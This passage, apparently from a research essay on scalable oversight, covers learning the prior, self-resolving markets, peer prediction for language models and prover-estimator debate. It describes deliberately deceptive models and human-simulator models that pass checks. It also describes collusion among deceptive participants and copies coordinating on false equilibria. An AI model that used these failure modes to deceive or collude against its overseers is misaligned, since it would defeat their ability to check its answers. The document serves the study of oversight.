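After their debate experiments, Barnes and Christiano looked to Christiano's earlier proposal, learning the prior (also called imitative generalization), for help in trusting what models learn from data. Under the proposal, people rather than the neural network decide how to apply what is learned from resolved questions to unresolved ones.

Barnes illustrated it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky happens to be standing on snow. A neural network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that a husky is any picture whose lower half is mostly white. Both rules fit the labels perfectly, but only the first works for a husky on grass. People who have never heard of huskies would still find the second rule absurd. The proposal uses their judgment in three steps:

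1. An algorithm searches for a set of notes, *z*, that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known labels.
2. People use the notes to label a sample of the new photographs.
3. Developers train a model to imitate these human labels, and use it on the rest of the new photographs.

The search in the first step maximizes

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes in advance. The sum adds up, over all the labelled examples, the log of the probability that people with the notes give to the correct label *y* for example *x*. If the two husky rules predict the labels equally well, the sums are equal. If people find the rule about white pixels 1,000 times less plausible, its total is lower by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so the search picks the sensible rule.

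For forecasting, the labelled examples could be questions from the past few years, and the new ones could be questions about the coming years. The final model imitates people only on questions drawn from the same set that it will later answer. Developers can check its answers to a random sample of these questions against what people with the notes would say, without waiting for any outcome. The people may be wrong, but if the model behaves well on resolved questions and switches to some other rule on the rest, the checks have a good chance of exposing it.

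The method could also help with obfuscated arguments, because good notes would summarize what a debater learned from examples it can't reproduce in a debate. People could check that summary against the data during training.

It is hard to write notes that contain everything a neural network has learned and that people can still understand. Describing how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing examples, and a text that replaced a whole network could be enormous. The notes could instead include a neural network, with labels explaining what each part detects. But someone could label the part that detects snow as the husky detector, and it would do just as well on the original photographs. People would have to notice that the "husky detector" ignores ears, fur and tails. A large network would have a great many such labels, and people might need debate or a similar method to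 evaluate them. An argument that the labels are correct could then be obfuscated too.

According to a comment on *notes on learning the prior*, such a system is safe only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that the probabilities it computes, using a simplifying assumption, are so good that anything else the model has learned matters less than the available safety margins. The second is that something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge works, and developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. If the first condition fails, learning the prior depends on progress in eliciting latent knowledge, the same problem that makes the approach attractive.

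### How far the skill carries over

Training experiments give mixed support to relying on transfer. Chandak and colleagues reported calibration gains that carried over to other benchmarks, but Ye and colleagues got mixed results with the same method. The predictor in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* fell below chance without fresh results, which is a worse sign for training a forecaster once and then no longer checking it.

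These experiments measured transfer from one set of questions with known answers to another. An experimenter cannot grade a model on a question with no available answer, and can only imitate the situation by withholding answers during training and revealing them afterwards. For example, a developer might train on questions that resolve within a month and test on ones that take a year, or train on small programs and test on large ones. If models kept answering honestly across many such gaps, it would be reasonable to expect them to do so across the next one.

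The human simulator would pass all of these tests too, if it predicts what evaluators conclude once they have the answers. A developer can try to catch a model that predicts ordinary evaluators by thoroughly investigating questions those evaluators might get wrong. If the model's answers differ from the truth on one question in 1,000, investigating 1,000 questions at random gives a 63% chance of including at least one such question, and investigating 5,000 gives a chance above 99%. But a model that predicts what a thorough investigation would find still looks the same as an honest one. Better investigations leave fewer questions on which the two models differ, but the remaining ones are too expensive to investigate.

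Christiano has said that he doesn't know whether training on short-term predictions would produce honest long-term ones. He thought such transfer was less likely for some other kinds of knowledge. A model might predict what a person called Alice will say next by modelling her thoughts, but it would need extra machinery to describe those thoughts in words that people understand, and training it to predict her words doesn't reward developing that machinery. On this view, training is more likely to transfer to forecasts of distant events than to explanations of why a system acted as it did, because the forecasts take the same form as the answers the model was trained to give.

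### Checking forecasts against one another

Overseers can find some errors without waiting for any outcome, because probabilities have to fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 probability that a system will still be safe in thirty years, and a 0.5 probability that it won't. These add up to 1.1, so at least one is wrong. Lowering each by 0.05 reduces the combined Brier penalty by 0.005 whatever happens:

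| | Penalty if the system is safe | Penalty if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

Checks like this also work for actions that nobody takes. If a forecaster says a company has a 0.5 chance of releasing a system, and that a release would have a 0.4 chance of causing an accident, the forecaster should give a 0.2 chance to a release followed by an accident. If it gives 0.05 instead, the overseer knows the forecasts contradict each other, even if the company never releases the system. Developers could train a model to avoid such contradictions on any question, including those that never resolve.

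Consistency is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, however. A forecaster that gives a claim a probability of 0.45 and its negation 0.55 is just as consistent as one that gives them 0.55 and 0.45, and only an outcome could show which is better. The human simulator may be perfectly consistent too. In the example that Christiano and colleagues analyse, it derives all its answers from a single model of how a person sees the world, so the answers are consistent with each other even when that person has been fooled.

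Consistency checks can at least stop a forecaster from being vague about an obfuscated argument. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a 0.999 chance of being sound when all the earlier ones are, it can't also claim to be 99% sure of the whole argument. But it can give each step 0.99999 and be 99% sure of the whole argument without contradicting itself, and only checking the steps would show that it was wrong.

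The contradictions can also be hard to find. A set of 1,000 forecasts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and some contradictions appear only when many forecasts are combined. In the number example, a forecaster might accept the test showing that factors exist and still give each of a thousand intervals a probability of zero. The overseer can detect this contradiction only by adding up all thousand probabilities. That is easy for a thousand intervals, but nobody could finish the addition for as many intervals as a 617-digit number allows.

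## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Even if the outcome never becomes known, a sponsor can pay forecasters by comparing their reports with one another. The simplest rule rewards two people whenever their answers match. Lehmann illustrates its weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. If one player recognises the species but doubts that the other will, they do better by answering "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", so they keep their extra knowledge private.

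*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that try to fix this. One is a market that settles on its own last forecast. Another scores a language model's answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers.

### How a self-resolving market pays

A self-resolving market pays forecasters by a later forecast instead of an observed outcome. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, forecasters arrive one at a time and each reports once:

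1. A forecaster sees all the earlier reports and some private evidence, and states a probability.
2. A random draw then ends the market with a small fixed probability. Otherwise the next forecaster arrives.
3. When the market ends, the last report becomes the reference.
4. The sponsor pays the last few forecasters a flat fee.
5. The sponsor pays everyone else for how much their report improved on the one before it, judged by the reference.

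The payment in the last step is

payment = *r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

where *q* is the forecaster's report, *q*₀ is the previous report and *r* is the reference. This is a market scoring rule with a probability in place of the outcome. It measures the improvement in cross-entropy, which is the average logarithmic penalty a report would receive if the answer were "yes" with probability *r*.

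Suppose a market opens at 0.5, and each forecaster privately receives a clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The market happens to stop after nine reports. Six clues point to "yes" and three to "no", so the last forecaster, if honest, reports 0.927. The sponsor pays the last six forecasters a flat fee and scores the first three.

| Forecaster | Clue | Previous report | Own report | Payment |
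|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.275 |
| Second | Yes | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.126 |
| Third | No | 0.845 | 0.7 | −0.126 |

The third forecaster was honest and expected to gain about 0.066 when it reported, but it lost money because most of the other clues pointed the opposite way.

Because the process stops at random, forecasters can't know whose report will be the reference. A sponsor who wants 20 reports on average sets a 5% chance of stopping after each report.

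### Why the last few forecasters get a flat fee

A forecaster whose report strongly influences the reference can raise its score by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first forecaster's evidence will lead it to a probability of either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second forecaster has almost no evidence of its own. The market opens at 0.5, and the first forecaster arrives at 0.49. If it reports 0.49, the second forecaster reports about the same, and the first scores almost nothing. If it reports 0.99 instead, the second believes it and reports about 0.99, and the first scores about 0.64. The lie scores higher because cross-entropy rewards agreement on a near-certainty more than agreement on a probability near 0.5.

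The remedy is to put enough other forecasters between the liar and the reference that their evidence outweighs the false report. With clues that are right 70% of the time, each additional forecaster lowers the theoretical limit on the lie's influence by about 8%. At that accuracy, the paper's formula requires at least six later reports, so the example pays the last six forecasters a flat fee.

With enough later reports, honesty is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that a forecaster who expects everyone else to be honest, and who takes earlier reports at face value, expects to lose by reporting anything other than its belief. If the sponsor doesn't know enough about the evidence to calculate the exact number of later reports, it can still choose one that limits the expected gain from lying to a small amount. The result rests on five assumptions:

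- Forecasters are rational and care only about their expected payment, and they all know this about one another.
- They have a *common prior*. Before seeing private evidence, they all assign the same probability to each combination of answer and evidence, and they all know this.
- Different evidence leads a forecaster to different beliefs, so the others can infer its evidence from its report.
- The forecasters' private evidence is independent given the true answer, like separate noisy measurements of the same quantity.
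- Each forecaster's evidence is at least slightly informative, and no single piece of evidence is conclusive.

The common prior is a demanding assumption. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered using self-resolving markets to decide whether one claim is relevant to another. They concluded that the markets need a common prior to be truthful, though they might still be useful without that guarantee. Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's priors often differ widely. He thinks the standard assumptions fit tasks where people only pass on a signal, such as labelling data, but not more complex tasks.

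### Everyone repeats the same report

Besides the honest equilibrium, there can be an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which everyone gives the same report whatever their evidence. Suppose the first forecaster says 0.9 and everyone expects all later forecasters to repeat it. A forecaster who privately believes 0.3 would lose about 0.79 by reporting it, because the reference will be 0.9, and would lose nothing by repeating 0.9. Nobody can therefore gain by being honest alone.

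Srinivasan and colleagues can't eliminate this equilibrium, but their payment rule makes it unattractive. The sponsor pays only for improvements, so when forecasters repeat one another, every scored forecaster after the first earns exactly zero, whereas they would expect to earn something in the honest equilibrium. A rule that rewarded agreement would pay them in full for the same repetition.

Some other equilibria pay better. For example, if all forecasters swap "yes" and "no", they earn as much as they would by being honest. The paper describes this kind of coordination as extremely unlikely. A variant of the market that scores each report against the report made a fixed number of steps later is more vulnerable. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0 and 1, so that each report completely reverses the previous one and perfectly matches the one it is scored against. The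 formula then gives them infinite payments. Scoring every report against the same reference report prevents this.

People do find such equilibria in practice. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than workers who received a flat fee. Lehmann cautions that the game was easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort. But AI training also repeats a game many times, and copies of the same model may coordinate more easily than strangers.

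### The replication market that settled on its final prices

One real market settled on its own forecasts, though its organisers had not planned this. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (2019), Forsell and colleagues invited psychologists to bet on whether 24 published findings would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. According to *Predicting replicability* (2021), the market was open for two weeks, and an automated market maker set prices with a logarithmic scoring rule. The replications took much longer than expected, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. According to Lehmann, no participant objected.

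The market correctly predicted 75% of the replication results. This is weak evidence for self-resolution because, as Lehmann notes, the traders thought they were in an ordinary prediction market. Such markets normally pay according to actual replications (*Replication Markets*, 2020), so the traders had the usual reason to forecast the results. They learned about the other payment rule only after trading. Their accuracy shows that psychologists knew something about which findings would replicate, and their lack of complaints suggests that they found the settlement fair.

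Laboratory tests come closer to the right comparison. Ahlstrom-Vij had people estimate the share of black balls in an urn, some in an ordinary market and others in a market that settled on its own closing price. The two markets were equally accurate. But Lehmann reports that few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have understood how the markets differed. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues found that three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. On yes-or-no questions, none of the three did better than chance. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their own design empirically.

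### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without correct answers or a strong judge. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, tries to predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another's. The answer it reads is the source, and the one it predicts is the target. The source's score is

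score = ln *P*(target | source) − ln *P*(target)

For example, suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 without help. If reading the source raises this probability to 0.5, the source scores about 0.92. If reading the source lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores about −0.69. Every participant serves as a source for every other, and its final score combines the results.

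The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is correct. The idea is that an honest, informed answer helps predict even wrong answers, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An uninformed answer helps less in predicting an informed one.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. Some may give the same score, however, because if all participants swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would carry just as much information about one another. A second theorem allows priors to differ within limits. If the participants and experts come from the same population and there are enough of both, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying.

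For the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The answers came from four copies of the same Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the pairs recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, and it worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

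Peer prediction resisted deception best when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a gap of more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. Testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror depends on it, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm.

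The same pattern appears in a test of whether each method's scores correlate with correctness. The participants were models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and the table gives the correlation for each method.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
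| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong label. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results by subject, the overall correlation for peer prediction was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that resistance to deception also varies by subject because priors differ less in science and mathematics.

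Results were also uneven across pairs of models. An honest copy of a model scored higher than a deceptive copy of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models served as expert and participants.

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues list collusion as the main limitation. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Even then, if the others' answers stayed the same, a participant generally scored higher by answering honestly than by deceiving.

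### Evidence that overlaps and evidence that works only in combination

Self-resolving markets can handle at least some obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether the 617-digit number has factors, and each forecaster privately runs the Miller–Rabin test with their own random choices. A run misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, and separate runs are independent given the number. This setup nearly fits the theorem's assumptions, except that a run showing the number is composite is conclusive. The market would end with a probability close to 1 that factors exist, without anyone finding one. A dishonest argument that divides the possible factors into intervals would not affect that result.

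The theorem does not cover evidence that is informative only in combination. Suppose two forecasters each privately see a digit, 0 or 1 with equal chances, and the answer is "yes" if the digits differ. The first forecaster's digit gives no information about the answer, so it honestly reports 0.5 whichever digit it saw. The second can't tell from this report what the first saw, so it also reports 0.5. The market's forecast therefore stays at 0.5, even though the two digits together determine the answer.

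Conjunctive arguments have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a hundred forecasters each check ten steps of the 1,000-step argument that is equally likely to be honest or to contain exactly one flaw, and none of them finds a flaw. The strength of this evidence that the argument is honest depends on which steps they checked.

| Steps that the 100 forecasters checked | Probability that the argument is sound |
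|---|---|
| All checked the same ten | 0.5025 |
| Each checked ten at random, separately from the others | 0.73 |
| Each checked a different ten, covering all 1,000 | 1 |

Only the random checks satisfy the independence assumption. If every forecaster checks the same steps, they all have the same evidence, so the last forecaster's report is no better a stand-in for the truth than the first's.

If the forecasters divide up the steps, their evidence becomes more valuable as it accumulates. The first clean check raises the probability by 0.0025, while the last raises it by about 0.01 and settles the question. The theorem relies on evidence having diminishing value, as independent evidence normally does. Forecasters who know how the work was divided and report honestly would still reach the right answer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that honest reporting is their best strategy. They would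 also have to check every step, and the overseer's original problem was that this takes too much work.

Scoring forecasts against later forecasts can also penalize a forecaster who is the only one to see through an argument. Suppose everyone else accepts the argument that the 617-digit number has no factors, and the market stands at 0.05 for "it has factors". One forecaster has run the test and reports 0.99. If later forecasters ignore this report and the market returns to 0.05, the honest forecaster loses about 4.2, whereas repeating 0.05 would have lost nothing.

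The theorem rules this out by assuming that later forecasters can infer the evidence behind the report and will update on it. Real forecasters might see only that a stranger disagrees with an argument they find convincing. The last forecaster then has the same role as the judge in market making, and the honest forecaster has to persuade it using only a number.

### Errors that copies share

Copies of one model are an extreme case of overlapping evidence. Suppose a model is right about a type of question 80% of the time, and its copies always make the same mistakes. If ten copies answer "yes", the probability of "yes" is still 0.8, assuming both answers were equally likely at first. Someone who treated the copies as independent would multiply the odds by four ten times and get 0.999999. A self-resolving market of these copies could settle on a false answer even if every copy reported its belief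 honestly.

Peer prediction can reward shared errors, because an answer that contains a mistake helps predict other answers with the same mistake. To test whether the method merely favours the majority, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts still resisted deception better. The researchers found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. These tests address part of the concern, but models from different families can still share mistakes that come from similar training data.

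Their method also scores the whole text of each answer, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so the reasoning counts for much more than the conclusion. This could favour an obfuscated argument that many participants repeat. In an invented example, a short, correct verdict that raises the expert's probability for the target's conclusion from 0.5 to 0.99 scores about 0.68, while a source that repeats the target's false argument and raises the probability of each of 500 words by 1% scores about 5. Qiu and colleagues instructed the deceptive participants to give convincing false answers, but did not test arguments whose flaws the honest participants could not find.

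### Settling on evidence instead of beliefs

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may not be independent given the answer alone, since it can also depend on each forecaster's effort and expertise. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a later proposal by Srinivasan and others to collect forecasters' reasons instead of their probabilities. Reasons can show which information is new and which is shared. In the example with the two hidden digits, the first forecaster could say what it saw. But asking for reasons brings back argument, and somebody has to judge whether the reasons are good.

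Hossain and colleagues let traders in a prediction market submit evidence as well as forecasts. If no outcome is available, the market settles after collecting a set number of pieces of evidence. It picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. Their main example is deciding which of two language models is better at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers the question correctly. If one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the other 50, the market might pick the first with a probability of 73% or 88%, depending on a setting that controls the randomness.

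This ties the result to material that outsiders can inspect rather than to the last forecaster's belief. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting beliefs. The proof assumes the evidence is genuine, and they propose that a language model check it and that traders stake money to dispute the model's decisions. They considered using peer prediction for these checks but found that its guarantees don't hold when the same people trade and verify.

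The rule for settling the market suits test questions better than arguments in which every step must hold. It counts each piece of evidence separately as supporting or opposing an answer, which Hossain and colleagues call a simplification. If traders submitted all 1,000 steps of an argument with one flawed step, and the checker correctly identified it, the count would still be 999 to 1 in favour of the false conclusion.

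## Probability estimates inside a debate

In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, responds by assigning a probability to each subclaim and doesn't have to name a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol for arguments like the one about the 617-digit number, where it is clear that some step is false but neither model can find it.

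### Rounds and rewards

The prover first answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states a probability for "yes". A random draw then comes out "yes" with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small opening reward, *w*. Each round after that goes like this:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
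2. The prover breaks the claim into *q* subclaims that settle it under an agreed rule, such as "true if all of them are true".
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim an answer, and the rule turns the answers into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
5. If the prover said "too low", it receives the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. If it said "too high", it receives the negative of this, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing.
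6. The prover picks one subclaim as the claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw. The prover must give its evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to what came before. The game is zero-sum, so the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Most of the scoring doesn't require an independently known answer, because each forecast is checked against the forecasts for its subclaims. An opponent chooses which subclaims to examine, and the judge decides the claim at the lowest level. Without these checks, an estimator's forecasts could be consistent with each other and still wrong at every level.

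The rewards grow by a large factor each round. With a factor of 100 and three rounds, the reward weights might be 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0.2. To stay consistent, it must also give some of the subclaims probabilities that are too low. A prover that knows the answers picks the subclaim with the largest error, says "too low", and does the same in every round. If the estimator switches to accurate probabilities partway through, they contradict its earlier estimate and the prover is rewarded. Otherwise, the prover is rewarded when the judge confirms the last claim. The prover can lose at most 0.0101 in the first two rounds, so an error of 0.05 in the last round more than offsets that loss.

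### The estimator and the composite number

Suppose the prover claims that a large composite number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten intervals and makes ten subclaims, each stating that one interval contains no factor. The estimator has run the fast primality test, so it gives the main claim a probability near 0. The test does not locate the smaller factor, so the estimator gives each interval a one in ten chance of containing it, and each subclaim a probability of 0.9.

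The prover can't gain from these figures if it doesn't know where the factor is either, because the subclaim is true nine times in ten whichever interval it picks. The table shows what the prover would receive, before weighting, for saying "too low" if somebody could settle the claim at that point.

| Claim | Estimator's probability | Gain if true | Loss if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
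| No factor in one interval of ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No factor in one interval of 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| No factor in one interval of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 |

Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, and the average is still zero. The original debate rules would have required the estimator's side to find the right interval three times in a row.

The estimator must also get the relations between the subclaims right. If it treated the ten intervals as independent, the chance that all ten subclaims are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That contradicts the near-zero probability it gave the main claim, so the prover could say "too low" and gain the difference. The estimator avoids this by stating that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. In market making, the forecaster doubted each step separately, which left open how the doubts were related. Here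 the estimator has to state how they are related, and the next verdict tests that statement.

### Why the prover cannot exploit the estimator's errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every dishonest prover, there is a similar defence. The estimator's probabilities can be *indistinguishable* from the truth, meaning that any test the prover could base on its own strategy gives nearly the same average result on the true answers as on answers drawn from those probabilities.

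The proof builds such an estimator by repeated correction. With *q* subclaims there are 2^*q* possible patterns of true and false answers, and the estimator starts by giving them all the same probability. Whenever some test can distinguish the estimator's draws from the truth by more than a small margin δ, a correction shifts the probabilities to shrink the difference. For example, a prover that has noticed that factors fall in the last interval more often than one time in ten will pick that interval and say "too high". That strategy is a test that the estimator fails, so a correction lowers the estimator's probability for that subclaim. The number of corrections needed before no test succeeds is at most proportional to 2^*q*/δ². Since every way of picking subclaims and directions is such a test, the prover's expected reward in each round is then below 2δ.

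Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. It proves that a suitable estimator exists but does not guarantee that training will find one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train the protocol, using small language models, in which the estimator's calibration did not reliably improve.

The argument also requires the estimator to have access to whatever the prover knows. Suppose the prover made the composite number by multiplying two secret primes. It can then pick an interval it knows is empty, answer "too low", and gain 0.1 every time. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two players are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could be allowed to read the prover's thoughts or context. He wrote that the guarantee fails if the prover is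 a much stronger model.

### What the theorem guarantees

Call the length of the question *n*, the number of rounds *d* and the correct answer *L*(*x*). The prover's answer to question *x* is *A*(*x*), and η is a margin of error that the developer chooses. The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, it has a strategy that earns an expected reward of at least (1 − ε)*w* against any estimator, however powerful. Here ε is the size of error that a stable argument has to tolerate.
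- **Soundness.** For every prover strategy there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most *w* · P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] + η. This holds even if the argument is unstable and nobody can find its flaw.

A prover that always lies therefore earns at most η on average, while an honest one with stable arguments earns nearly *w*. If the prover knows a stable argument for every question, it answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium. Developers can also monitor the prover's average reward, because a low average means that training has not produced the honest behaviour they wanted.

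In the corrected paper, the estimator is a circuit of size

O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²)

whose gates can each consult the prover's strategy. The first version had 2^(2*q*) in place of 2^(3*q*). Either way, the cost is exponential in the number of subclaims per round, because the estimator has to represent every pattern of answers. With ten subclaims, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. With 20 it is about 10¹⁸, and with 99 about 10⁸⁹. The theorem treats *q* as a constant, since it doesn't grow with the length of the question, but the constant can be far too large for any computer.

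The margin η also affects the size of the estimator. In the first version *w* is 1/*n*, so to catch a prover that lies on a tenth of questions, η must be below 0.1/*n*. The estimator's size then grows at least as fast as *n*³, so the protocol saves computation only if the full argument is longer than the estimator is large. But prover-estimator debate gives a much stronger signal than a recursive debate where the opponent picks subclaims at random. If *n* is 1,000 and the full argument has *n*³ steps, random picking finds a single flaw once in a billion debates, while prover-estimator debate gives a usable signal after about a thousand.

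Both parts of the theorem take human judgment as the standard of truth. Another commenter on the same post imagined people who rate every claim with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could choose wording that makes human judgments contradict one another. The estimator would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving answered that debate is a faster way to carry out a very large human evaluation. If people's biases would lead the slow version, which examines every branch, to a wrong answer, they can do the same to the fast version.

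### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims' probabilities change the main conclusion's probability only a little. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's is off by at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The honest prover needs a stable argument because a dishonest estimator could otherwise deny a true conclusion through errors in the subclaims' probabilities that are too small to be worth exposing.

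Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. To claim consistently that the conclusion is false, the estimator must also claim that at least 17 of the 66 papers fail to support it. If it spreads those failures evenly, it gives each of the 66 a probability of 49/66, or about 0.74, of supporting the conclusion. The prover picks any one of them, claims that its probability is too low, and gains 0.26 when the judge confirms that the paper supports the conclusion.

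| Argument for a true conclusion | Error per subclaim needed to deny it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 0.02 | 50 |
| All of 1,000 steps must hold | 0.001 | 1,000 |

ρ is 4 when there are many papers and two thirds of them support the conclusion. With a bare majority of 50 in 99, the estimator only has to report that one of the 50 papers fails and that it can't identify which.

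Brown-Cohen and colleagues overlooked some estimators when they first defined stability. Their original definition limited errors in *conditional* probabilities (each subclaim's probability given the answers drawn for the earlier ones). The corrected version of July 2026 instead limits errors in *marginal* probabilities (each subclaim's overall chance of being true).

The difference matters when an estimator's errors are correlated. In the example with 66 supporting papers, an estimator might assign a 4% chance that 17 of them, chosen at random, all fail, and a 96% chance that none does. Each paper's overall probability is then off by only about 0.01, but the conclusion's is off by 0.04, about 4 times as much. The conditional errors are much larger, because after one failed paper this estimator gives the next one about a 25% chance of failing. The original definition covered only estimators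 whose conditional errors stayed small after every possible sequence of answers. If those errors never exceeded 0.01, the chance of 17 failures would be less than one in a trillion, so the majority would look almost perfectly stable. However, a prover sees only one draw per round, and 96% of the draws from the correlated estimator contain no failures.

The paper's first version also proposed a way to make arguments stable, based on von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. For every judgment the argument needs, the prover collects many independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. If nine pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time when they are independent, but 10% of the time when they all rest on the same source. The protocol cannot check for independence, so the judge must establish it another way.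 The 2026 forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* tries to formalize this weakness. If the evidence is correlated, the voting version may have a different answer from the original question, so safety also depends on independence.

Irving added that the prover must know the answers to its subclaims. Without that condition, anyone could make an argument look stable by rewriting it as a problem in algebra where one mistake changes a large share of the answers. Every claim would then have plenty of evidence, but the prover would have no practical way to work it out.

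### Sampling subclaims instead of forecasting them

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works for the same class of problems and doesn't use forecasts. Alice states her answer, breaks the question into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true to do either. In the last round, the judge checks one claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

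He does need to know how to weight his random choice. He assigns each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He also makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this smallest sum is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*. If Alice's conclusion is false and he picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sum.

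If Alice says that 66 papers out of 99 support her conclusion and the conclusion is false, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says 50 out of 99, a single error would overturn the result, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If all *q* subclaims have to hold, the total is *q*.

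These totals equal the values of ρ in the table because fractional block sensitivity and the corrected form of stability are the same quantity, calculated in two ways. One calculation finds how far an estimator can push the conclusion while staying close to the truth on each subclaim, and the other finds how well a random search can catch a liar. The two results are equal by linear programming duality, a standard theorem about such optimization problems.

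If every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ, a false answer survives one debate of *d* rounds with a probability of at most 1 − 1/ρ^*d*. Repeating the debate about ρ^*d* log *n* times makes it very unlikely that Alice's false answer survives every time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over five levels, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but ρ^*d* is only 1,024 if ρ is 4.

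The protocol of Li and colleagues also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. The result for prover-estimator debate describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. The estimator that defeats a dishonest prover may therefore have to change if the prover later learns a new strategy. In the newer protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*. Bob's sampling rule works against anything Alice does, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins whatever Bob does. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions.

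### Whether forecasting did the work

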